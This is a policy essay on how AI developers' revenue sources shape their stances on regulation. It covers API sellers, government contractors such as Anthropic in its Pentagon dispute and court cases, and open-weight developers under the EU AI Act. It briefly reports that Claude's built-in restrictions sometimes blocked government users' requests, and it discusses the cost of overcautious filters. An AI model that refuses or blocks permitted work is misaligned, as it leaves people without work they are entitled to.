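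Other insurers sell cover for poor AI performance. The reinsurer Munich Re has done so since 2018. In 2025 the startup Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. An insurer has to evaluate the system before pricing this kind of policy, so a deployer that wants cover has another reason to choose a model with good test results.

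This private market both supports and weakens the case for regulation. If customers trust existing certificates, a legal audit requirement brings few new sales to a developer that already has them. It would help that developer mainly by making rivals pay for audits too, and it could be a nuisance if it required the same evidence in a different format.

### What business customers don't pay for

A bank wants a model that calculates correctly, protects customers' data and stays online. It gains almost nothing if the developer makes the model less useful to someone planning a biological attack, because the victims would mostly be strangers. It has no reason to pay extra for that work unless a law requires it to or it fears for its reputation. Neither a SOC 2 report nor an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a model is safe in this respect.

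Some of the work AI companies do for business customers also improves safety. The controls that keep a bank's data private may also help to stop someone from stealing a model's weights, and a model that resists manipulation is safer for a bank and harder for a criminal to misuse. But business demand can also discourage safeguards. A drug company doing legitimate research on viruses may prefer a supplier whose model refuses fewer questions about them.

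Charging by the token strengthens this pressure because each blocked request is a lost sale. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, businesses paid it roughly $147 million a day. If an overcautious filter blocked 1% of that use and Anthropic didn't charge for it, the company would lose about $1.5 million a day. It would lose even more by dropping every customer who breaks its rules.

The developer has reasons to accept these losses. Some customers who break its rules may be copying its models, and a public disaster could drive away the banks and hospitals that pay for reliability. Still, the benefit of catching one more dangerous request is uncertain and goes mostly to other people, while the lost sale reduces the developer's revenue in the next billing period.

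An order to withdraw a model would reduce API income the same day, since customers pay only for the requests they make. Monthly subscribers would have paid already and might keep using an older model. Under its terms, Anthropic does not have to compensate customers when the law forces it to suspend a service, but customers on standard terms can end the contract at any time by giving notice. Minimum spending commitments, which some OpenAI customers have, would reduce the loss for a while.

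Businesses that build products on a developer's model would also lose sales if the model disappeared, so both they and the developer are likely to oppose a proposed power to block releases.

### IBM, Cohere and Mistral

IBM, Cohere and Mistral also earn income from businesses, but in their policy statements they mostly favor rules on how people use AI, not rules on models. This suggests that business income alone doesn't make a company favor rules on models.

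In May 2023 Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked a US Senate subcommittee for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. That September, IBM urged Congress to reject a licensing system for AI. It also argued that the law should hold both creators and deployers of AI accountable and give neither immunity.

A rule on how AI is used would shift some compliance costs to IBM's customers, which fits its interest as a model supplier. But IBM also builds AI applications for clients, so the rule would still apply to some of its own work. IBM's position on immunity is harder to explain by revenue alone, although it may expect accountability to benefit a supplier with a long record of serving banks and governments.

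Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, made a similar argument in November 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. He wanted the Act to regulate the safety of finished products and argued that this would affect models indirectly. Application makers facing strict rules would look for models and tools that helped them comply, and model makers would compete to supply them. This business case for assurance depends on deployers being able to compare models. In the game that Laufer and colleagues analyzed, a weak rule on deployers led the model maker to do less safety work.

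Cohere, a Canadian company that sells mainly to businesses, published a safety framework for its models in 2025. The framework concentrates on harms that are likely when companies use AI, such as insecure code and discrimination, and judges risk largely by the setting in which a customer deploys the model. This emphasis on uses matches what Cohere's customers pay for, though the framework is a company policy and not a proposal for a law.

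All three companies signed the voluntary safety commitments that governments announced at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and in 2025 they signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Neither required them to get a license before releasing a model.

IBM, Cohere and Mistral also differ from Anthropic in ways that have little to do with their customers. They generally train smaller models, and they let people download the weights of many of them. Mistral and Cohere also have far less revenue, so a fixed cost takes up a larger share of it. Selling to businesses seems to make a company comfortable with certificates and rules on how models are used, but an outsider cannot infer from this whether the company will support binding rules on the models themselves.

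### What to expect from an API seller

These predictions are for a large developer that earns most of its income from business customers.

A large company that sells model access to businesses will probably support a transparency rule that asks for documents it already gives its customers. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it noted that the bill would formalize practices the company already followed. A smaller seller will probably accept the same rule but ask for an exemption or a simpler form. If a large seller opposed a bill that required little more than a published policy, that would count against the prediction about large sellers.

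An API seller will probably resist audits less than a consumer company would. It will want a single audit that satisfies several governments and that it can share confidentially with customers. It would probably object if auditors were allowed to read customers' traffic or had to publish every weakness they found. This prediction would be wrong if the seller fought a confidential audit that duplicated little of its existing work, or if it asked for the audit to be published in full.

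A developer's position on liability depends largely on who can sue. It should have little objection to a rule that only moves losses between itself and its business customers, because it can change its prices. It is likely to resist new liability to the public, especially if the law also stops it from passing the cost to those customers by contract. A cap on damages in return for oversight would appeal to a rich developer. Support for unlimited liability to injured members of the public would be strong evidence against the prediction.

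A company that sells model access is likely to oppose giving a regulator open-ended power to block releases, and to object even more to orders that withdraw a model customers already use. It may accept a narrow power that applies equally to its competitors, sets a short deadline for the regulator and lets existing customers keep an older model. If such a company asked for a broad power without these limits, its revenue model would not explain its position well.

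## Companies that sell to governments

A government that dislikes its AI supplier's terms can negotiate or buy elsewhere, as a bank can, but it can also bar other companies from dealing with the supplier or threaten to force the supplier to sell. AI companies that want government contracts therefore have to consider how the government will react to their positions on safety. The best-documented example is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

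### Laws for everyone and terms for suppliers

A government can impose safety requirements on AI companies as a lawmaker or as a customer. California's SB 53 is a law that legislators had to debate in public, and it covers every large frontier developer, including those that sell nothing to the state. A safety requirement in an agency's contract binds only the companies that want the contract, and a senior official can change it with a memo.

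Contract requirements can be stricter than the law. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how a defense agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance. To be sold to the Pentagon, Claude also needed a security authorization for government cloud services. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new version before approving it for operations, whereas SB 53 does not require outside testing.

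But a customer can also ask a supplier to remove safeguards. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Under such a term, the supplier can't restrict any use of the model that the law allows.

A supplier that wants limits on military use should prefer a statute that also binds its rivals over a contract term that it alone insists on. If Congress required a human decision before every lethal strike, for example, fully autonomous strikes would be unlawful, and no company could win a contract by offering to allow them.

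### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer.

The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security customers. Its usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model.

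In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, concerning autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

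Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe products out of government systems. He also raised the opposite possibility of declaring the company essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compelling it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

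Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal notice arrived on March 4.

The government had rarely used these powers. Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier case, a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties, and no known case against an American company. The Pentagon also kept negotiating. Under Secretary Emil Michael's memo behind the designation warned against relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party", but two days after the memo's date, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

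### How OpenAI framed its limits

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI said publicly that the agreement also limited domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. However, it accepted lawful use as the general standard and tied the limits largely to existing laws and Pentagon policies. OpenAI also planned to run its own technical safeguards, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that reached the press.

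It is unclear which company's approach was stricter. A limit tied to current law or policy may weaken when officials change either, while Anthropic's prohibitions would have stayed the same. But a working technical safeguard can block a forbidden request as it arrives, which Anthropic's contract terms could not do. The Pentagon probably cared more that OpenAI did not claim a right to forbid lawful uses.

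### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. Judge Rita Lin heard one in San Francisco. The other went directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
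| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | March 26: ban blocked | April 8: request to pause the designation denied |
| Main ruling | August 27: government's actions unlawful | September 25: designation upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Lin's rulings separate the government's powers as a customer from its powers as a sovereign. Her March injunction left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic and use other suppliers. In August she held that the government went far beyond ending a contract when it permanently banned Anthropic across all agencies and ordered private companies to boycott it. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

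Much of the government's technical case had also failed by then. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

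The government had a stronger argument about future versions of Claude. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior through training, and the Pentagon will need new models to keep up. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit majority wrote that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". The statute covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product to deny its function. In the majority's view, whether that risk exists "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

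The majority could also point to past events. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. One known case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Judge Lin saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with Anthropic's fix. More seriously for the Pentagon, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to that use.

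In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute makes the wider case for the government. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that when a supplier of critical technology "reserves control over lawful military uses", commanders cannot be certain what they may do with the technology. The D.C. Circuit majority likewise held that weighing such risks was up to the president and the secretary.

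Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that the 2018 law covers deceptive and subversive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions," according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her objection is serious because other developers also train restrictions into their models.

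The two courts do not contradict each other on what the statutes mean, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower one. They disagree about motive. Judge Lin concluded that Anthropic's public criticism prompted the punishment, while the D.C. Circuit majority blamed the company's refusal to accept an essential contract term. Michael's memo gave both reasons, describing a risk that rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms and again when it talked to the press.

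On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

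For now, the situation resembles the one MeriTalk described after the split rulings in the spring. Anthropic cannot sell to the Pentagon but can work with other agencies, and defense contractors may use Claude outside their Pentagon work. The administration seems divided. In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Yet according to news reports cited in Judge Lin's order, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, by April.

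### The contract was small, but the threat was large

The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year over two years. That was about 2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue and is about 0.15% of its annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic could easily afford to refuse if only the contract were at stake.

The designation put far more at risk because it also affected Anthropic's customers. Defense contractors that had built Claude into their products began looking for replacements. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defense. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that, if the full ban took effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients,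 and that the ban would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026.

The estimate came from Anthropic, which had a reason to describe the damage as severe, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government had not rebutted it. The D.C. Circuit was less alarmed in April, when its order described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

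If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, the loss would be 20 times the contract's maximum annual revenue. Even a one in ten chance of such a loss would have an expected cost of $200 million, as much as the whole two-year agreement. The threat of punishment can therefore influence even a company that earns almost nothing directly from the government.

Anthropic's revenue kept growing through the dispute and more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026. The government's lawyers cited this growth as evidence that the designation had not harmed the company's reputation. Judge Lin gave the argument little weight because her injunction had already blocked most of the ban.

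Refusing also won Anthropic some consumers. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps the day after the ban, and some ChatGPT users announced that they were canceling. The ranking reflects many downloads within a short period, but it doesn't measure how many people gave up ChatGPT, paid for Claude or were still using it a month later. Since Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, consumers probably explain little of its growth that spring.

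### The government contractor defense

Working for a government can also reduce what a company owes after an accident. The leading US case is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash into the sea off Virginia but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the water pressure. A jury awarded $725,000.

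The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a military contractor does not have to pay for a design defect under state law if it meets three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications for the equipment.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that the government is immune from suits over many of its own policy choices, including how to balance safety against military performance. If contractors had to pay for those choices, they would charge the government more. The defense lowers the accident payment D in the expression F + vQ + pD for government work, although meeting the specifications may raise the fixed cost F.

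The defense fits custom equipment better than standard products. The Court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number and happens to get hatches that open outward. The government did not choose that hatch design, so the manufacturer has no special protection. A general-purpose model that the developer trained before the government bought it resembles a stock helicopter. The developer of a model trained for the military to a detailed written standard would have a better claim. An "any lawful use" term would not help much, because it describes what the customer may do and does not specify how the supplier should build the model.

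How judges would apply these conditions to AI is uncertain. For example, a specification might require a model to recognize a certain type of vehicle 99% of the time. If the model mistook an ambulance for a tank, the supplier could argue that the government had accepted a 1% error rate. The victim could answer that nobody in the government chose the flaw in the training data that caused the mistake. Courts also disagree about whether the defense covers nonmilitary products, so it may not help a company whose model wrongly denies someone a public benefit.

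The third condition gives contractors a reason to be frank with the government in private. Amodei's emails explaining why Claude was not ready for autonomous weapons are the kind of warning that could protect a supplier later. The defense does not require anyone to warn the public, so a contractor that thinks only of its liability will document its concerns, send them to the agency and otherwise keep quiet.

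Large customers can take back some of this protection through their contracts. OpenAI, for example, lifted part of its liability cap for US government buyers.

### Do contractors want strict standards and stay quiet?

The theory of raising rivals' costs suggests that established contractors will favor demanding security standards. A company that already has a clearance would lose little if the government made clearances harder to get, while a newcomer that waited 18 months for one could miss $150 million in sales on a contract worth $100 million a year. Startups would be least likely to survive the wait, and many foreign developers could not qualify at all.

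The motive is clear, but there is less evidence that AI companies act on it. The existing standards came from the government's own security needs, so a supplier's compliance doesn't show that it asked for them. The standards also protect a supplier only from its competitors, and the government can still switch to another approved supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that he "had many other vendors to choose from", even though the company had its clearance and years of praise for Claude's performance.

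The second prediction, that contractors avoid public quarrels over safety, has better support from the behavior of the Pentagon's other suppliers. Hegseth said they had never raised Anthropic's concerns. That may overstate their silence, since OpenAI negotiated some limits of its own and publicly opposed the designation. But OpenAI settled its terms with the Pentagon first and did not make the deal depend on how the government treated Anthropic.

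The outside briefs in the D.C. Circuit fit the same pattern. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in their personal capacities. TechNet and three other technology trade associations also supported it. No rival developer of large models filed a brief under its own name. Companies can object to a customer's conduct through a trade association without signing the objection themselves. But Microsoft, which resells Claude, openly backed Anthropic in the San Francisco case, perhaps because the ban threatened its own sales.

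Google has handled its own disagreements over military work with less confrontation. In 2018, thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. In response, Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025 and won its Pentagon agreement a few months later. A company can decline military work without punishment if it leaves when a contract ends and the government does not yet depend on its product.

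Anthropic is the exception, because a company guided only by revenue would probably have compromised quietly with billions of dollars at risk and several competitors ready to replace it. Anthropic told the court that giving up its two limits would "contradict our deeply held values". It may also have expected to lose employees or business customers if it gave in. It earned little directly from the Pentagon, which made refusal possible but does not explain it.

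### What to expect from a government seller

These predictions apply to a company that wants to keep or win large government contracts. How strongly they apply depends on both the company's direct sales to agencies and its income from customers who would have to drop the product if the government banned it.

A company that sells to governments will probably accept laws that require a published safety policy, because agencies already ask for more detailed information in private. It will want permission to leave out anything classified. Incident reporting is harder for it to accept, since a state's emergency office may have no right to learn about a failure on a classified network. The company will likely ask for an exemption or for permission to report only to the agency concerned. If it supported public reports on military incidents, that would be strong evidence against this prediction.

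A company that sells to governments is likely to support independent audits if the agency's own tests count towards them and auditors need a security clearance. Those conditions would save it money and make it harder for newcomers to compete. It would give up that advantage if it asked for audits that any qualified outsider could perform.

A company that sells to governments is likely to oppose any liability bill that would weaken the government contractor defense, and may ask for similar protection on civilian government work. It should worry less about a power to block releases than a company that sells only to businesses, provided that national security customers can get an exemption. An exempt customer would keep paying during a hold, and its purchases might even sustain the company until the hold ended.

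The company's interest in federal preemption of state AI laws depends partly on who is in office. State laws often have little effect on federal work, so the direct saving from preemption may be small. But if the administration wants to displace those laws, defending them publicly risks annoying the company's largest potential customer, so the company will probably support preemption or say little.

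Companies that sell to governments will probably be most cautious about supporting limits on the government's own use of AI. A seller may privately want Congress to decide what the military can do with its models, since a law would spare it from having to refuse, but it will rarely say so while negotiating a contract. If a company that depends heavily on defense revenue openly campaigned for a legal ban on autonomous weapons, its revenue model would be a poor guide to its behavior.

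## Companies that release model weights

Once the Pentagon has deployed Claude, Anthropic can neither see how officers use it nor switch it off. A company that releases an open-weight model has the same problem with everyone who downloads it, and it usually doesn't know who they are. This makes some safety rules much harder for it to follow than for a closed developer, meaning a company that keeps its weights private.

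### How giving a model away can pay

The simplest way to earn money from free weights is to run the model for people who would rather not run it themselves. Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, lets anyone download its Qwen models and charges businesses to use them on Alibaba Cloud. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) cites a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Each derivative comes from someone who has learned to work with Qwen and might later pay Alibaba for hosting. Mistral also sells hosting, and it limits commercial use of some of the weights it has released, so businesses need a paid license.

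A company can release model weights for free and still have a growing paid service. Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup, passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue in early March 2026, a month after it released its Kimi K2.5 model, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026).

But any cloud company can host free weights too, and competition between hosts should push the price down towards the cost of computing. Moonshot AI addresses this in the license for Kimi K3, whose weights it published in July 2026. The license requires a company that sells access to K3 to get a separate agreement if it and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million over 12 months. Willison (2026) points out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the license for an earlier model, K2, only required very large products to display the model's name. The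 newsletter Interconnected calls the new threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from hosting its K3 model, according to China Economic Review's *China's Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), which cites Reuters. The talks were at an early stage in August. The Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn reports that smaller cloud companies had already signed similar deals. Most hosts charge the same price as Moonshot, $15 per million output tokens. At a 30% share, Moonshot would receive $4.50 of that, and the host would pay for the processors.

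Nvidia can afford to give models away because it sells the chips that run them. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia gains from every additional model that creates demand for chips, whoever trained it. For other companies, a free model is a cheaper input. A software firm that spends $100 million a year on API access would save $60 million if it could do the same work with an open model at 40% of the cost. Meta released its Llama models partly for this reason, before it turned to closed models in 2026.

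Free model weights also put pressure on rivals' prices. If they forced Anthropic to cut its prices to businesses by 10%, the company would lose more than $5 billion a year in revenue at its third-quarter pace. A cloud or chip company would lose little from the same price cuts and might gain, because customers who pay less for models can spend more on computing.

### Rules that an open developer cannot follow

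A safety rule burdens an open developer more if complying requires the developer to recall the weights, monitor how people use them, or prevent anyone from removing the safeguards.

If the European Commission ordered a recall of a model, a closed developer would switch off access. An open developer could delete its own copy and ask Hugging Face and the licensed hosts to do the same, but copies on other people's machines would keep working. If a law only requires the developer to stop distributing the model, complying may cost an open developer less than a closed rival. If the law requires that no copy can run, an open developer cannot comply, so the law effectively bans releasing weights. Meta and the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, both opposed California's SB 1047 partly because of what it would have required of open developers.

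Liability for modified versions is a second problem, because the chance of an accident, p in the expression F + vQ + pD, would depend on the people who modify the model. If each of Qwen's 150,000 derivatives had a one in a million chance each year of causing $100 million in harm, a law that made Alibaba pay for all of it would cost the company an average of $15 million a year. Alibaba could not pass this cost on as an API seller might, because it collects no fee from most of its users. The K3 license disclaims all liability for the model and its output but, like Anthropic's terms, cannot bind an injured person who never agreed to it.

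In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) treats a company that modifies a model as the new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵ operations. Few modifications currently reach this level, as the Commission acknowledges, and retraining a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes far less computing. But the threshold is only an indication of whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the underlying test. The Commission could therefore still argue that someone who removes the safeguards has become the provider.

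Monitoring duties are practical for very large models. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, so most customers will use it through a host that can watch the traffic. Moonshot wrote K3's license to earn money, but the license could also help it detect misuse if hosts share usage data. Wallstreetcn reported that Moonshot and the large cloud companies had not yet agreed on what data Moonshot would receive. The license would not help with companies that run K3 internally, which need no agreement, or with models small enough to run on a laptop.

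An incident-reporting rule can be easy or impossible for an open developer to follow, depending on its wording. Reporting incidents that the developer learns about from hosts, researchers or the press costs little. But the developer could not meet a duty to detect incidents, because it would have to see conversations on other people's computers. One part of the EU's duty is easier for open developers, because it counts the theft of a model's parameters as a serious incident, and anyone can already download an open model's parameters.

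Other rules, such as those requiring a developer to publish a safety policy, test a new model for dangerous capabilities or summarize its training data, cost open and closed developers about the same because the work comes before release. Testing may cost somewhat more for an open model if the evaluator also has to check how easily the safeguards can be removed. A company's size affects how heavy these expenses are more than its openness does. The $5 million safety policy from the earlier example would have taken 5% of Moonshot's recurring revenue in March 2026, although SB 53 exempts a company that small from its heavier duties.

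### How a legal definition of "open" changes what companies release

Some laws exempt open models from certain duties, so legislatures have to decide what counts as open. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies this choice as a game between a model maker and a deployer. It builds on the same earlier work as the backfiring analysis.

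The paper measures openness on a scale from 0, fully closed, to 1, with every component public and no limits on use. The regulator sets a threshold θ, above which a model counts as open, and a penalty for models below it. The penalty can represent the compliance costs that an open model avoids. The model maker and the deployer first agree on how to divide the revenue, then the model maker chooses how open to be, and finally the deployer improves the model. More openness makes improvement cheaper for the deployer, but the model maker gives up fees and gains only reputation.

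The model maker will meet the threshold only if the penalty is at least

θ(δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − cα₁)

Here α₀ is the model's performance before the deployer improves it, α₁ is its performance afterwards, δ is the model maker's share of revenue, ε is the value of a better reputation, and c is the cost of running the model. The expression in brackets is the cost of opening the model completely, which is the lost fees plus the work of preparing a release, minus the gain in reputation and the saving on hosting.

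Suppose both performance figures are 1, the companies split revenue equally, ε is 0.1 and c is 0.01. Full openness then costs the model maker 0.5 + 1 − 0.1 − 0.01 = 1.39. With a penalty of 0.3, it will meet an openness threshold of 0.2, which costs 0.278. Raising the threshold to 0.5 makes the model less open, because meeting it would cost 0.695 and the model maker closes the model and pays the penalty instead. If the regulator also raises the penalty to 0.6, neither choice is profitable and the model maker keeps the model off the market.

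Qiu and colleagues find that the effect on profits depends on how good the model is before the deployer improves it. For a weak model, a suitable threshold can leave both companies better off, because the deployer's improvements create revenue that a closed version would not have earned. For a strong model, a threshold that the model maker is willing to meet shifts profit from the maker to the deployer. Companies with the best models therefore have the most to lose from openness rules. This fits the market, where closed models have generally stayed some months ahead of open ones.

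The game leaves out safety risks and competition between model makers. It also understates what an open developer can earn, because it assumes reputation is the only reward for full openness. In practice, Alibaba's hosting income and Moonshot's revenue shares reduce the cost of opening a model.

### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

Xu and colleagues add a competitor. In their game, a developer sets a fee for its API or hosting service and decides how much of its weights, documentation and tools to disclose. A deployer builds an application on the model. In the next period, the competitor offers an alternative at a low fee, and the deployer can switch.

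Disclosure has two effects on the developer's business. It makes the model cheaper to adapt, so the deployer uses it more. But it also makes switching easier, since the deployer can reuse public tools with the rival's model. Experience works the other way, because what the deployer learns about one family of models makes that family cheaper to adapt later. The deployer stays if

kQ ≥ η

where Q is its use of the model in the first period, η is the developer's openness, and k measures how much the deployer learns from use.

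The table shows an example using numbers from Xu and colleagues' illustrations. The deployer earns 5 per unit of use, the developer can charge a fee of 2.5 or 0.5 per unit, and openness ranges from 0 to 1.5.

| Strategy | k | First fee | Openness | First-period use | Second-period use | Developer's total fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.13 | 14.06, on the rival's model | 7.81 |
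| Defend | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 7.50 | 7.92 |
| Dominate | 0.26 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.42 | 13.55 | 9.49 |
| Full openness required by law | 0.26 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.13 | 14.06, on the rival's model | 7.81 |

When deployers learn little that ties them to one model, keeping them is too expensive. The developer then chooses a strategy called Harvest, in which it opens the model fully, charges a high fee while it can and lets deployers leave. When deployers learn more, keeping them becomes profitable. Under Defend, the developer still charges a high fee but discloses little, so that switching remains hard. When learning is stronger still, the developer chooses Dominate and cuts its fee so that deployers use the model heavily and gain enough experience with it to stay, even though it is fairly open.

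A law that requires full openness changes nothing under Harvest, and it improves matters under Defend because use rises in both periods. Under Dominate it can do harm, because the developer can no longer keep the customer and so has no reason to charge a low fee. It goes back to charging the high fee, and in the example, first-period use falls from 5.42 to 3.13. Cheaper adaptation of the rival's model makes up for some of the loss later. Total welfare, which combines the benefits to users and all the companies, falls by 13.0 in the first period and rises by 8.4 in the second, a net loss of about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

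The trap occurs only under fairly special conditions. At a k of 0.25, the developer would still choose Dominate, but the same law would raise total welfare. The trap can also disappear if deployers can transfer their experience to another model. The mandate also cuts the developer's fees by 18%, even though its model was already nearly as open as possible. This result is more useful for predicting a company's position, since it suggests that a company may campaign to be allowed to release weights and still oppose a requirement to release them.

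### The EU's exemption and its limits

The EU's AI Act requires less paperwork from developers of open-source models. *Article 53* exempts them from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. Those outside the EU also don't need to appoint a representative there. All open-source developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

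To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and let anyone use, modify and share the model without charge. The Commission's guidelines allow developers to charge for hosting or support if it is optional. A license does not qualify if it restricts the model to research, limits the number of users or requires a separate commercial license for certain uses. A company that gives weights away and sells optional hosting can therefore keep the exemption, but one that charges large users for a license cannot.

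K3's license almost certainly fails this test, and Moonshot has little reason to change it. If large clouds sold $500 million of K3 services a year, a 30% share would bring Moonshot $150 million, far more than the documentation is likely to cost. In the terms of Qiu and colleagues' game, the penalty is too small to make Moonshot meet the threshold.

The most capable models get no exemption. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, whatever the license. The developer cannot avoid this classification by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission considers them a way to manage the risk, not evidence that the risk is absent.

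Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €100 million in turnover, the maximum fine is 15% of turnover. The maximum is therefore highest, relative to turnover, for small companies that train very capable models, and several of these companies release their model weights.

### The letter of July 24, 2026

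When K3 was released, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Twenty-five companies and organizations responded on July 24 with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked policymakers to expand access to computing, invest in shared datasets and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defended distillation as a widely used technique but accepted that unlawful copying of closed models is a legitimate concern.

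More than 270 had signed the letter by August 3, according to Microsoft's copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which has a longer list of names. The table groups some of the signatories by their main business.

| Main business | Among the first 25 | Among those who joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Nvidia, Dell | AMD, Intel |
| Cloud computing and hosting | Microsoft, IBM | Amazon, CoreWeave, Together AI |
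| Open-weight models and services around them | Mistral, Arcee AI, Reflection | Cohere, AI21 |
| Software that uses models | Palantir, Box, ServiceNow, Replit | SAP, Notion |
| Advertising | Meta | Google |
| Investment in startups | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | General Catalyst |
| Access to closed models | None | OpenAI |

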